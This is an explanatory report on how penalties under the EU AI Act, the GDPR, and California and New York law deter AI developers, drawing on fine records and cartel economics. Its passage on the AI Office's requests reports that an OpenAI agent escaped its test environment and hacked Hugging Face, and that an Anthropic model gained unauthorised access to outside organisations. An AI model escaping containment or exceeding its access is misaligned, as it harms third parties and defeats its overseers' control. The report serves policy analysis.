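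The 7% ceiling applies to a short list of practices that the Act forbids outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. A developer that skips a safety test on a powerful model faces the 3% ceiling in Article 101. For comparison, the ceiling is 4% under the GDPR and 6% under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

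Christoph also gives a maximum fine of 1% for a model provider that refuses to hand over information, but Article 101 sets it at 3%, the same as for the violation itself. If the maximum for refusing were only 1%, a guilty provider would do better to refuse every request. Article 99 does have this weakness, because the maximum fine for lying to the authorities about an AI system is lower than for most of the violations that a lie might hide.

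For small firms, Article 99 sets the maximum fine at the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. A start-up with turnover of €10 million faces a ceiling of €300,000 for most violations, where the ordinary rule would allow €15 million. Since July 2026 the lower figure has also applied to companies the Act calls small mid-caps, except for banned practices. These companies have fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover, according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a guide from a trade association.

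Article 101 has no such rule. A small company that trains its own general-purpose model could in theory face a €15 million fine on €10 million of turnover, although the Commission must keep the fine proportionate. Above €500 million of turnover, 3% is more than €15 million, so the percentage sets the maximum fine.

Both articles use turnover in "the preceding financial year", which in EU competition law means the year before the fining decision. If the Commission reads the AI Act the same way, a growing developer's ceiling rises while the case goes on, which reduces the benefit of paying late. If the €40 billion developer doubles its sales in the five years between the violation and the decision, its ceiling rises from €1.2 billion to €2.4 billion. At a discount rate of 10%, the higher ceiling is worth about €1.5 billion on the day of the violation, still more than the original €1.2 billion.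 A company whose sales fall over the same period would face a lower ceiling.

### What determines the actual fine

Article 99 lists ten things that an authority should consider:

- the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, including how many people it affected and how badly
- earlier fines by other market surveillance authorities for the same violation
- earlier fines under other laws for the same conduct
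- the company's size, turnover and market share
- any other aggravating or mitigating factor, such as money gained or losses avoided through the violation
- cooperation with the authorities
- the company's degree of responsibility, given the precautions it had taken
- how the authority learned of the violation, and in particular whether the company reported it
- whether the company acted intentionally or negligently
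- what it did to reduce the harm

The reference to money gained is the closest the Act comes to Becker's condition. An authority that can estimate G may raise the fine above it, up to the ceiling. But the list contains no instruction to divide G by the chance of catching the violation, which deterrence would require when most violations go undetected.

Article 101 gives the Commission a shorter list of factors for setting fines on model developers, and the list does not include the developer's gain. The Commission could still argue that the gain bears on the "gravity" of a violation, or that a fine below the gain would not be "dissuasive", as the article requires. If the developer appealed, the Commission would have to make that argument in court.

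Two of the ten factors also affect detection. Credit for self-reporting gives a company some reason to report its own violations. Credit for cooperation applies once the authority has started asking questions, so a developer that expects to cooperate if caught can count on a lower penalty without reporting anything first.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act, mainly to simplify compliance. Its largest effect on penalties was to delay the rules for "high-risk" systems. For systems used in areas such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until the rules apply, no company can break them, so the 3% ceiling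 on penalties has no deterrent effect. Most systems put on the market before those dates are exempt unless their makers change them significantly.

The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The Commission's power to fine their providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Providers of models that reached the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

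The amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems whose maker developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. For these systems, the office can now impose periodic penalty payments, which are fines that accumulate daily until a company does what the office has ordered. The maximum is 5% of average daily turnover. For the developer with €40 billion in annual turnover, that is about €5.5 million a day, or €164 million over 30 days.

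A daily penalty starts only after the authority has identified the company and told it what to do, so the company will almost certainly pay for each further day it refuses. The penalty can therefore be much smaller than a one-off fine would need to be to end a continuing violation, but it does little about a violation that ended before anyone noticed.

The daily penalties apply to AI systems but apparently not to models themselves. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when explaining how the Commission should set the amount, but it sets no daily rate and gives no explicit power to impose such a payment. A developer might therefore face daily penalties over its chatbot but only a single fine over the model inside it.

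### The AI Office's powers

Christoph describes three stages in the Commission's powers over model providers. The Commission can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or in the most serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that on 11 September 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of a recall.

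*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations, lets the Commission ask for the source code, the model's weights and the systems that host it, with as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were looking at, so the provider can't easily learn which tests the Commission ran and prepare for the next round.

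Evaluation is a good way to find out whether a model is dangerous now, but it reveals little about whether the developer tested the model before selling it. If a developer skips the test and the model turns out to be harmless, no one could detect the violation by examining only the model. To prove it, the Commission needs internal records or a witness.

The same regulation lets the Commission act before it has finished, or even opened, a case. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. This is the only power that could take away a developer's head start while it was still valuable.

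An ordinary case moves more slowly. The Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the violation, or after the end of a continuing one. A request for documents restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. At a discount rate of 10%, a fine paid ten years after the violation costs the developer 39% of its face value.

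The Commission may also settle for less than a fine. If a provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that no further action is needed. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and says that it may use formal powers if these are not sufficient. This is a sensible way to resolve honest disagreements about what the rules require, but a developer planning a violation could reasonably expect a conversation before any penalty. If it then agreed to run the missing test, it would still have launched several weeks early and might keep everything it had earned from doing so.

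### The first requests

The AI Office began using its powers within weeks of getting them, though accounts differ on the date of its first requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August 2026. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and so has direct knowledge of how the office deals with them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and puts the number of companies at more than 30. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), published that day, quoted the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, and put the number in the dozens. Most likely, the office sent the letters in late August and the news spread a week later.

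Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler said that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about the testing and risk-reduction duties in Article 55.

The EU AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, describes two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

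*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for further information in November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, while a developer may be testing a model it hasn't yet released. If the companies are right to think the Act doesn't apply to them, the probability of a sanction for this kind of accident is zero, however well the office investigates.

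There were no reports of a fine or a formal case against a model provider by late November. An open letter that Uuk describes was still urging the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, market removal and fines. Four months without a fine is weak evidence of leniency because such cases are slow. Christoph notes that under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months but fined none of them in the first year. Its first fine under that law, €120 million against the social network X, came in December 2025, two years after it opened the case.

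### How a violation would come to light

Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If the office did write to more than 30 companies, that is little more than one safety specialist for each, and some of the companies have thousands of employees. Pour Demain, a think tank that favours stronger AI rules, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph reports. The Omnibus has since added the AI systems described earlier to the office's workload. It also requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources", without specifying a number, and lets the office recover the cost of investigating a non-compliant AI system from the company responsible.

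Headcount is only a rough guide to how much the Commission can discover, because it can hire outside experts, and a few good engineers with full access to a model may discover more than a hundred officials reading documents. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. The regulation on procedure makes this shortage worse, though for good reason. It requires the Commission to consider whether an expert has worked for the provider, or any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months, and many of the best-qualified people will have done so.

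Outsiders can alert the office too. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies would notice missing documentation quickly because they need it for their own work. They are less likely to know whether the developer skipped a test, and they may hesitate to accuse a supplier their product depends on.

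Employees are better placed to detect a violation, because the engineers who were supposed to run a test know whether they ran it. They can report violations through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and a single report with the right document attached could be enough to both reveal and prove one. But so few people know the details of a violation that their employer could guess who reported it. Nobody has published figures on how often employees use the tool.

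The AI Office still depends on the companies for most of what it knows. In March 2026, before its enforcement powers applied, an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the Act already required (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The office can now require companies to answer its questions and punish them for false answers. But according to the open letter in Uuk's newsletter, the most demanding duties still depend on what providers report about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results.

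The likelihood of detection depends heavily on the violation. Anyone can see that a developer has failed to publish a required summary. A model that attacks another company will probably attract attention, since the victim has a strong reason to complain. Shortening a test saves a developer the most time of the three, and if the developer does it quietly and the model causes no visible harm, it could go undetected for years.

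### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest models. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty if such a company fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, fails to report a serious incident or doesn't follow its own safety framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

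The maximum fine of $1 million is just under 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company above the threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. OpenAI, at a pace of about $50 billion a year, takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to fine OpenAI 3% of its annual revenue.

That comparison assumes that one missing test is one violation. SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation, and no court has yet ruled on the question. A prosecutor might count each broken commitment, each model or each day separately. Even with a high count, the total would probably not exceed tens of millions of dollars.

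New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had passed caps of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down as a condition of signing. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

SB 53 has some useful provisions for detecting violations. It protects employees who work on serious risks from retaliation if they report a danger or a violation to the authorities, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But its definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which is probably why the breakout by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 triggered no duty to report.

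Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stronger California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices, and the penalty for later violations at 30%. If the computing cost $500 million, the developer would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation and up to $150 million for a later one.

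Unlike a fixed sum, the maximum fine under this formula would have grown with the size of the training run. But computing cost is a poor measure of what a developer gains. Two models that cost the same to train may earn very different amounts, and a company that found a cheaper way to train a dangerous model would have lowered its own maximum fine. The penalty would also have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped a test would usually have avoided the penalty if no accident followed.

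### A disclosure law without a minimum standard

SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing catastrophic harm. SB 53 dropped that duty. A large developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, which results it would find concerning and what it would do about them, but no official can reject its plan as too weak. A company can therefore comply by choosing a plan that is easy to follow, as Tyler Johnston pointed out in criticizing the law.

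The penalties also give developers a reason to make weaker commitments. A developer that promises four weeks of testing and does two has broken the law and risks a fine, while one that promises one week and does it has complied, despite testing less. After seeing OpenAI accused over the wording of its framework, a cautious legal department might advise its own engineers to promise less or use vaguer wording. SB 53 limits this by making developers publish and justify any important change to their framework within 30 days, but a developer whose framework was vague from the start has no change to explain.

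Supporters of disclosure reasonably reply that legislators don't yet know what the minimum should be. Researchers are still inventing the tests, and a standard written into law in 2025 might already be out of date. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto took this view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Published frameworks let outsiders compare developers, and may eventually show which practices should be compulsory.

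Disclosure also makes violations easier to detect, as in the OpenAI dispute. Under a general duty of reasonable care, a prosecutor would have had to show what a reasonable developer would have done, probably with expert witnesses on both sides. And because disclosure costs little, a developer gains little by refusing, so a modest fine may be enough to secure it. But that fine does not push a developer to take precautions it never promised to take.

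Europe's rules differ less from California's than the texts of the two laws suggest. The AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks, but the code of practice that most large developers have signed largely lets them define how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission can challenge a definition it finds too lax, a power California's attorney general lacks. It is not yet clear whether the Commission will do so against a company that has followed its own stated plan.

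### Federal bills

No federal law penalises developers for unsafe frontier models, but several members of Congress have proposed one. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and impose civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal evaluation programme or face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

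The table compares the main penalty caps for a developer with annual sales of 40 billion, in euros for the EU law and in dollars for the American laws.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Maximum | Share of annual sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 101 | In force | 3% of turnover | 3% |
| SB 53 | In force | $1m per violation | 0.0025% |
| RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | $1m, then $3m | 0.0025%, then 0.0075% |
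| SB 1047 | Vetoed | 10%, then 30% of computing cost | 0.125%, then 0.375%, if computing cost $500m |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Pending | $250,000 per violation per day | 0.019% for 30 days |

The total of a daily penalty depends on how long the violation lasts. If a developer releases a model without a required test, a court might treat the violation as complete on the day of release, and the maximum penalty under the Schatz–Warner bill would be $250,000. If the court instead treats the violation as continuing for as long as the untested model is on sale, the maximum would be about $91 million a year.

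## What do GDPR fines show about the chance and size of a sanction?

By late November 2026 there were no reports of a fine on a model provider under the AI Act, so the best European evidence about p and F comes from the GDPR, which has governed how organisations collect and use personal data since 25 May 2018. Its ceiling works like the AI Act's. For the most serious violations, an authority can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. It also covers many of the same companies. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all build AI models, and privacy regulators have fined each of them or one of their subsidiaries.

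The Commission supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, while national authorities enforce the GDPR. If a company operates across Europe, the authority in the country of its main EU base leads, and for much of the technology industry that country is Ireland. The GDPR record is therefore better evidence about how large a fine regulators are willing to impose, and how long they take to decide, than about how quickly the Commission would collect one.

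### €7.1 billion, mostly from a few cases

European authorities imposed €7.1 billion in GDPR fines between May 2018 and January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's annual *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), which covers the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. *Numbers and Figures* (2026), based on the law firm CMS's database of individual fines, reports 2,685 fines up to 1 March 2026, worth €6.11 billion in total, or €2.28 million on average.

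Amazon's €746 million fine probably accounts for three quarters of the gap between the DLA Piper and CMS totals. DLA Piper counted the fine two months before the Luxembourg court annulled it. CMS published its figures after the ruling and left Amazon off its list of the ten largest fines, and its *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026) records the fine as overturned. The CMS total also rose by only €488 million in a year that included a €530 million fine on TikTok, which suggests that CMS had removed a large older fine.

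Smaller differences in method could explain the rest. DLA Piper warns that its French figure may include fines under separate rules on cookies and electronic marketing. CMS leaves out 377 fines for which it lacks a full date or amount. Neither firm can count fines that authorities keep confidential.

The average fine of €2.28 million is a poor guide to any particular case because the ten largest fines in the CMS database add up to €4.2 billion, 69% of the total. The other 2,675 average about €710,000. Even that is probably well above the typical fine, because Spain imposed 1,048 of the fines and its average is much lower than in most countries. For an AI developer with billions in sales, a better guide is the fines on large technology companies, which received nine of the ten largest in DLA Piper's count.

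### How often a case ends in a fine

Between 2018 and 2023, 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities ended in a fine, according to noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025). The privacy campaign group noyb files GDPR complaints and wants authorities to impose more fines, but it calculated this rate from statistics published by the European Data Protection Board, the body through which national authorities coordinate.

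The rate varied widely between countries. Slovakia had the highest, at 6.84%, followed by Bulgaria at 4.19%, while Ireland's was 0.26%, France's 0.10% and the Netherlands' 0.03%. Ireland and France have still imposed the largest totals, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean small penalties. Some authorities also prefer other methods. CMS notes that Sweden's tends to begin with advice, reprimands or warnings.

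It would be a mistake to use 1.3% as the sanction probability. The sanction probability is the share of violations that end in a penalty, and noyb measured the share of cases. The two are related as follows:

share of cases fined = v × q

p = a × q

Here v is the share of cases that involve a violation serious enough to fine, q is the chance that the authority fines such a violation once it has a case, and a is the share of serious violations that lead to a case. noyb's 1.3% fits very different values of p, as two invented examples show. If a tenth of cases involve a serious violation, q is 13%, and if one serious violation in five leads to a case, p is 2.6%. If one case in 50 involves a serious violation, q is 65%, and if 90% of serious violations lead to a case, p is about 59%.

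v is probably small. Many complaints involve no violation, or one that the company corrects when asked. Ireland's regulator concluded 11,734 cases in 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary. It imposed four fines that year, roughly one for every 2,900 cases. Of the 208 cross-border complaints it concluded, 163 ended in an amicable resolution. A single case can also represent thousands of people. The complaint behind LinkedIn's €310 million fine came from a French non-profit acting for 8,540 users, according to Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision*.

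The share of violations that lead to a case, a, is much harder to estimate. People complain about what they can see, such as an unlawful cookie banner or an unanswered request for their data. They rarely know what a company does with their data, just as chatbot users can't tell whether the developer ran a safety test.

By noyb's count, its own litigation led to €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines that authorities imposed between 2018 and 2023, or almost 40%. If one well-organised group can account for that much, p probably depends as much on the skill of outside complainants as on the size of the regulator. The group also points out that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. It blames a lack of political will, but the figures would look the same if the authority had spent the money on advice. Hiring more people at the AI Office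 might likewise not raise p by much if they spend their time on technical dialogue.

### The largest fines as shares of turnover

The table compares the largest GDPR fine on each of six companies with its parent group's worldwide turnover in the year before the decision. The turnover figures come from company accounts, converted at the year's average exchange rate. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is private, so its figure comes from press reports of about $155 billion in revenue for 2024.

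| Company and year of fine | Fine | Group turnover | Share of turnover | Share of 4% ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, 2023 | €1,200m | €111bn | 1.1% | 27% |
| Amazon, 2021 (annulled) | €746m | €338bn | 0.22% | 5.5% |
| TikTok, 2025 | €530m | €143bn | 0.37% | 9.3% |
| Google, 2026 | €403m | €357bn | 0.11% | 2.8% |
| LinkedIn (Microsoft), 2024 | €310m | €227bn | 0.14% | 3.4% |
| Uber, 2024 | €290m | €34.5bn | 0.84% | 21% |

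None of these fines reached a third of the ceiling, and the median fine was about 7% of it. This share is s in the formula for F. For the developer with €40 billion in turnover, the ceiling under Article 101 is €1.2 billion, so a fine at the median share would be about €89 million, and one at Meta's share about €325 million.

These shares may underestimate the fine an AI developer would face. The privacy authority fined Amazon for its advertising practices, but Amazon earns most of its revenue from shops and cloud computing. Google's fine concerned location data, a small part of what the company does. A regulator that wants a proportionate fine for such violations will stay far below 4% of the whole group's sales. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI models, which the AI Act regulates, so the Commission could more easily justify fining them a high percentage of their turnover.

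However, the table contains only the largest fine on each company. Meta's other fines were much smaller relative to its turnover. In 2021, for example, the Irish regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million, about 0.3% of the group's turnover for the previous year. A developer should probably expect a fine below the table's figures, unless it has behaved unusually badly.

### €4 billion imposed, €20 million collected

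The Irish Data Protection Commission's table *Fines* lists €4.04 billion in fines up to 20 April 2026, of which about €20 million, or half a percent, had been collected. Meta paid €17 million of that in a single payment for a 2022 case.

Ireland collects small fines quite reliably. The regulator had collected 20 of the 23 fines below €1 million in the table, which were mostly on public bodies, charities and local firms. It had collected one of the 12 fines above €1 million, which were all on Meta, TikTok or LinkedIn. The other 11 were under appeal.

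The regulator fined Google €403 million in September 2026, which brought the total of its fines to about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million had been paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Google challenged the fine in court in November (The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026)). The same month, the regulator fined the company behind the dating app Tinder €11 million for how it handled users' requests for their data, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million* (2026).

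Because an appeal stops the regulator from collecting, a company with good lawyers has good reason to appeal even if it expects to lose. The appeals also delay one another. WhatsApp's 2021 fine followed a disagreement between national authorities, which the European Data Protection Board settled with a binding decision. WhatsApp challenged that decision in the EU courts. On 10 February 2026, about four and a half years after the fine, the top EU court ruled only that WhatsApp was entitled to bring the challenge, and sent the case back to the lower court to decide who was right (Court of Justice of the European Union's *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026)).

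Ireland's High Court has postponed Meta's appeal against a separate €265 million fine until the WhatsApp case is over, according to Business Post's *Meta’s €265 million DPC fine appeal adjourned until EU court WhatsApp decision*. The regulator said many other unpaid fines also depend on that case, as reported in The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

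TikTok's challenge to its €530 million fine moved much faster because the regulator had also ordered the company to stop sending Europeans' data to China unless it brought the transfers into line with the law. An appeal automatically suspends a fine in Ireland, but TikTok had to ask the High Court to suspend the orders. The court agreed on condition that TikTok did what it could to have its appeal heard by March 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok*. The hearing opened that month, and the court ruled in June, about 13 months after the regulator announced the fine. If Irish courts attached the same condition to every large fine, companies would gain much less from appealing.

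Commission fines under the AI Act should be easier to collect. Under the EU treaties, an appeal to the EU courts does not automatically suspend a Commission decision. Companies that challenge competition fines usually pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, so a developer would probably not keep its money for as long as WhatsApp has.

### Late fines and cancelled fines

A company that appeals a fine will probably still have to pay it. The Irish regulator told The Irish Times that it regarded none of its fines as uncollectable. TikTok's main Irish company has set aside more than €900 million for legal matters (The Irish Times' *TikTok’s Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (2026)), and TikTok's two Irish privacy fines come to €875 million. Accounting rules generally require a provision when a company is more likely than not to have to pay, so TikTok's accountants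 seem to be treating the unpaid fines as real liabilities, though the company can use the money until it pays.

WhatsApp's €225 million fine shows how much delaying payment can be worth to a company. If WhatsApp had paid in August 2026, five years after the decision, the fine would have been worth about €140 million on the day the regulator imposed it, at a discount rate of 10%. At 3% it would have been worth €194 million, and at 20% it would have been worth €90 million. WhatsApp had still not paid by then, so the actual values are lower.

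Interest would make up for some of this. The Irish Statute Book's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) lets a court confirm, replace or annul a fine, but its section on appeals does not mention interest. The section on unappealed fines, as printed in the Law Reform Commission's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), does not mention it either. A judge might take the delay into account when setting a new amount, but a company that appeals probably doesn't owe interest for the years it spends in court.

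The years before the decision also lower F, because F is the cost of the sanction on the day of the violation. Google's €403 million fine goes back to complaints from 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). Discounted at 10% a year, a payment of €403 million in 2026 was worth €188 million in 2018. If the appeal takes another five years, the figure falls to about €117 million. This calculation overstates the discount if the violation went on for years, since Google would also have received much of the benefit later.

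Long waits for a decision are common outside Ireland too. Dutch officials took almost six years to fine Netflix after a complaint in January 2019, and Norwegian officials took about six years to fine Microsoft's advertising company Xandr, according to noyb. France fined Google €50 million within about a year of the GDPR taking effect, so authorities can act quickly when they choose to.

Courts have cancelled some fines outright, including Amazon's and OpenAI's in March 2026. According to CNPD, the regulator that fined Amazon, that fine failed because the EU's top court changed the case law after CNPD had made its decision. Regulators can now follow the newer rulings, so future fines are less likely to fail for the same reason.

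The TikTok ruling was better for the regulator. The High Court upheld its findings that TikTok had broken the law, but cancelled the orders on data transfers and told it to reconsider them, according to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026). The court found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law, and had not explained why TikTok's privacy measures made no difference to the orders. Accounts differ on the fine. Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*, reports that the court left the €530 million fine in place. The law firm McCann FitzGerald says that the court upheld the regulator's right to impose fines but left the amount for a later judgment. McCann FitzGerald's account is more specific and probably right, so TikTok could still pay less.

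Three rulings are far too few to estimate r, the share of fines that courts uphold. But Amazon and OpenAI both got rid of their fines without having to prove that they had obeyed the law.

### Fines on AI developers

Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI was the first under the GDPR for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The regulator found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not told people enough about it. It also objected to OpenAI's handling of a March 2023 data breach and to the lack of age checks. It ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media as well.

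The fine was small in euros but fairly large relative to OpenAI's revenue at the time. Press estimates of its 2023 revenue run from about $1 billion to $2 billion, so the fine was around 1% of revenue, close to the percentage for Meta's record fine. Italy had already imposed a €20 million fine on Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition service from photographs on the web. That was the most Italy could impose on a company too small for the 4% rule.

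The Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it over jurisdiction a year later. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can now punish OpenAI for the launch. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the case, but *Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal analysis of the ruling, argues that the regulator may not have the power to do so. Ireland's authority over OpenAI comes from the company's Irish establishment, which did not exist when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If both the ruling and this argument are correct, a developer could launch first, open an office in a convenient country before any regulator reaches a decision, and escape punishment for any violation that ended before the office opened.

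The paper applies this to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek set up an office in the EU a month before the first fine, every pending case against it might collapse. The paper suggests that the EU's top court may have to settle the question. A developer could not avoid a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act this way, because only the Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, wherever the developer has its office.

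Other AI cases have produced little money so far. CMS mentions a €5 million Italian fine, apparently the one imposed in 2025 on Luka, which runs the companion chatbot Replika. The Irish regulator has opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts to train the Grok models, and The Irish Times reported that it began another investigation involving Grok in February 2026. Several other European authorities opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, but none had published a final decision on its launch by the time of the Rome ruling, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

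### Whether fines change conduct

In a survey by noyb, 67.4% of data protection professionals said that a fine on their own company would push its decision-makers towards more compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines on other organisations. If they are right, much of a fine's effect is on companies other than the one fined.

The survey is fairly weak evidence for this. It asked people whose job is to argue for compliance what would influence their employers, and they may find it useful to believe that fines work. The group that ran it also campaigns for more fines. Comparing what companies did after a fine with what similar companies did under no threat of one would be much more convincing.

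Some companies have changed their behaviour, but it is hard to attribute the changes to the fines. Amazon complied with the Luxembourg regulator's order before the court hearing. Google had changed several of its practices before the Irish decision. Both companies were also facing orders, lawsuits or bad publicity.

AI developers made some of their clearest changes without being fined. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training, Cross-Border Data Forum reports. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with better notices and technical safeguards. The Irish regulator also asked the High Court to stop X from using such posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop before the court ruled.

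An order can cost a company more than a fine. The High Court heard that the order on data transfers would cost TikTok $3 billion, according to a headline in The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026). That is nearly five times the fine. TikTok had an interest in making the loss sound large, but it also fought hard to have the order suspended.

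The Irish regulator's table lists nine fines on Meta and its subsidiaries, totalling €2.85 billion, but they provide very little evidence about whether Meta behaved better after being fined. The table gives inquiry numbers for eight of them, which show that the regulator opened all eight cases before it first fined the group in August 2021. Most of these fines therefore punished conduct from before Meta had been fined in Ireland.

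## What does cartel enforcement show about how high a penalty must be?

The GDPR record shows how much regulators fine companies, but rarely what the companies gained by breaking the law. Economists have compared fines with gains most often for cartels, which are secret agreements among competitors to fix prices. A cartel's gain is roughly the amount by which it raises the price above the competitive level, called the overcharge, multiplied by the quantity it sells. Researchers can estimate this gain from sales records, and authorities have caught hundreds of cartels since the 1960s. Cartels also try to leave no evidence, as does a developer that quietly shortens a test.

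### Landes's rule

In 1983 the economist William Landes, in *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations*, built on Becker's model to work out the right fine for a cartel. His rule is

fine = net harm to others ÷ probability of sanction.

In one example, a cartel overcharges its customers by $100 in total and causes a further loss of $50 because some people who would have bought at the competitive price no longer buy. Each case costs $10 to enforce, which brings the harm to $160. The authorities catch and convict one cartel in three, so the fine should be three times the harm, or $480.

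A fine equal to the gain would be $100. Since two cartels in three escape, the expected fine would be $33, and forming a cartel would still bring in $67 on average. The fine would have to be $300 for the cartel to break even, which is the gain divided by the one-in-three chance of being fined. Landes's fine is higher than that because the harm a cartel does exceeds its gain.

Landes based the fine on harm so that companies would still commit violations that do more good than harm. Suppose the cartel also cut its members' production costs by $70. It would still form, because its $170 gain would exceed the expected fine of $160. Society would be $10 better off, because the $70 saving exceeds the $50 loss plus the $10 of enforcement costs. The $100 overcharge doesn't affect this total because it only moves money from customers to the cartel. Secret price-fixing rarely produces such savings,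 so for most cartels the rule sets a fine well above the break-even level.

American law lets a cartel's victims sue for three times their losses, which is a rough way of dividing by the probability of punishment. Sidak, in *Antitrust Treble Damages and Economic Efficiency*, quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner's view that tripling deters too much when that probability is above 33% and too little when it is below.

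### Inferring detection from cartels' lifetimes

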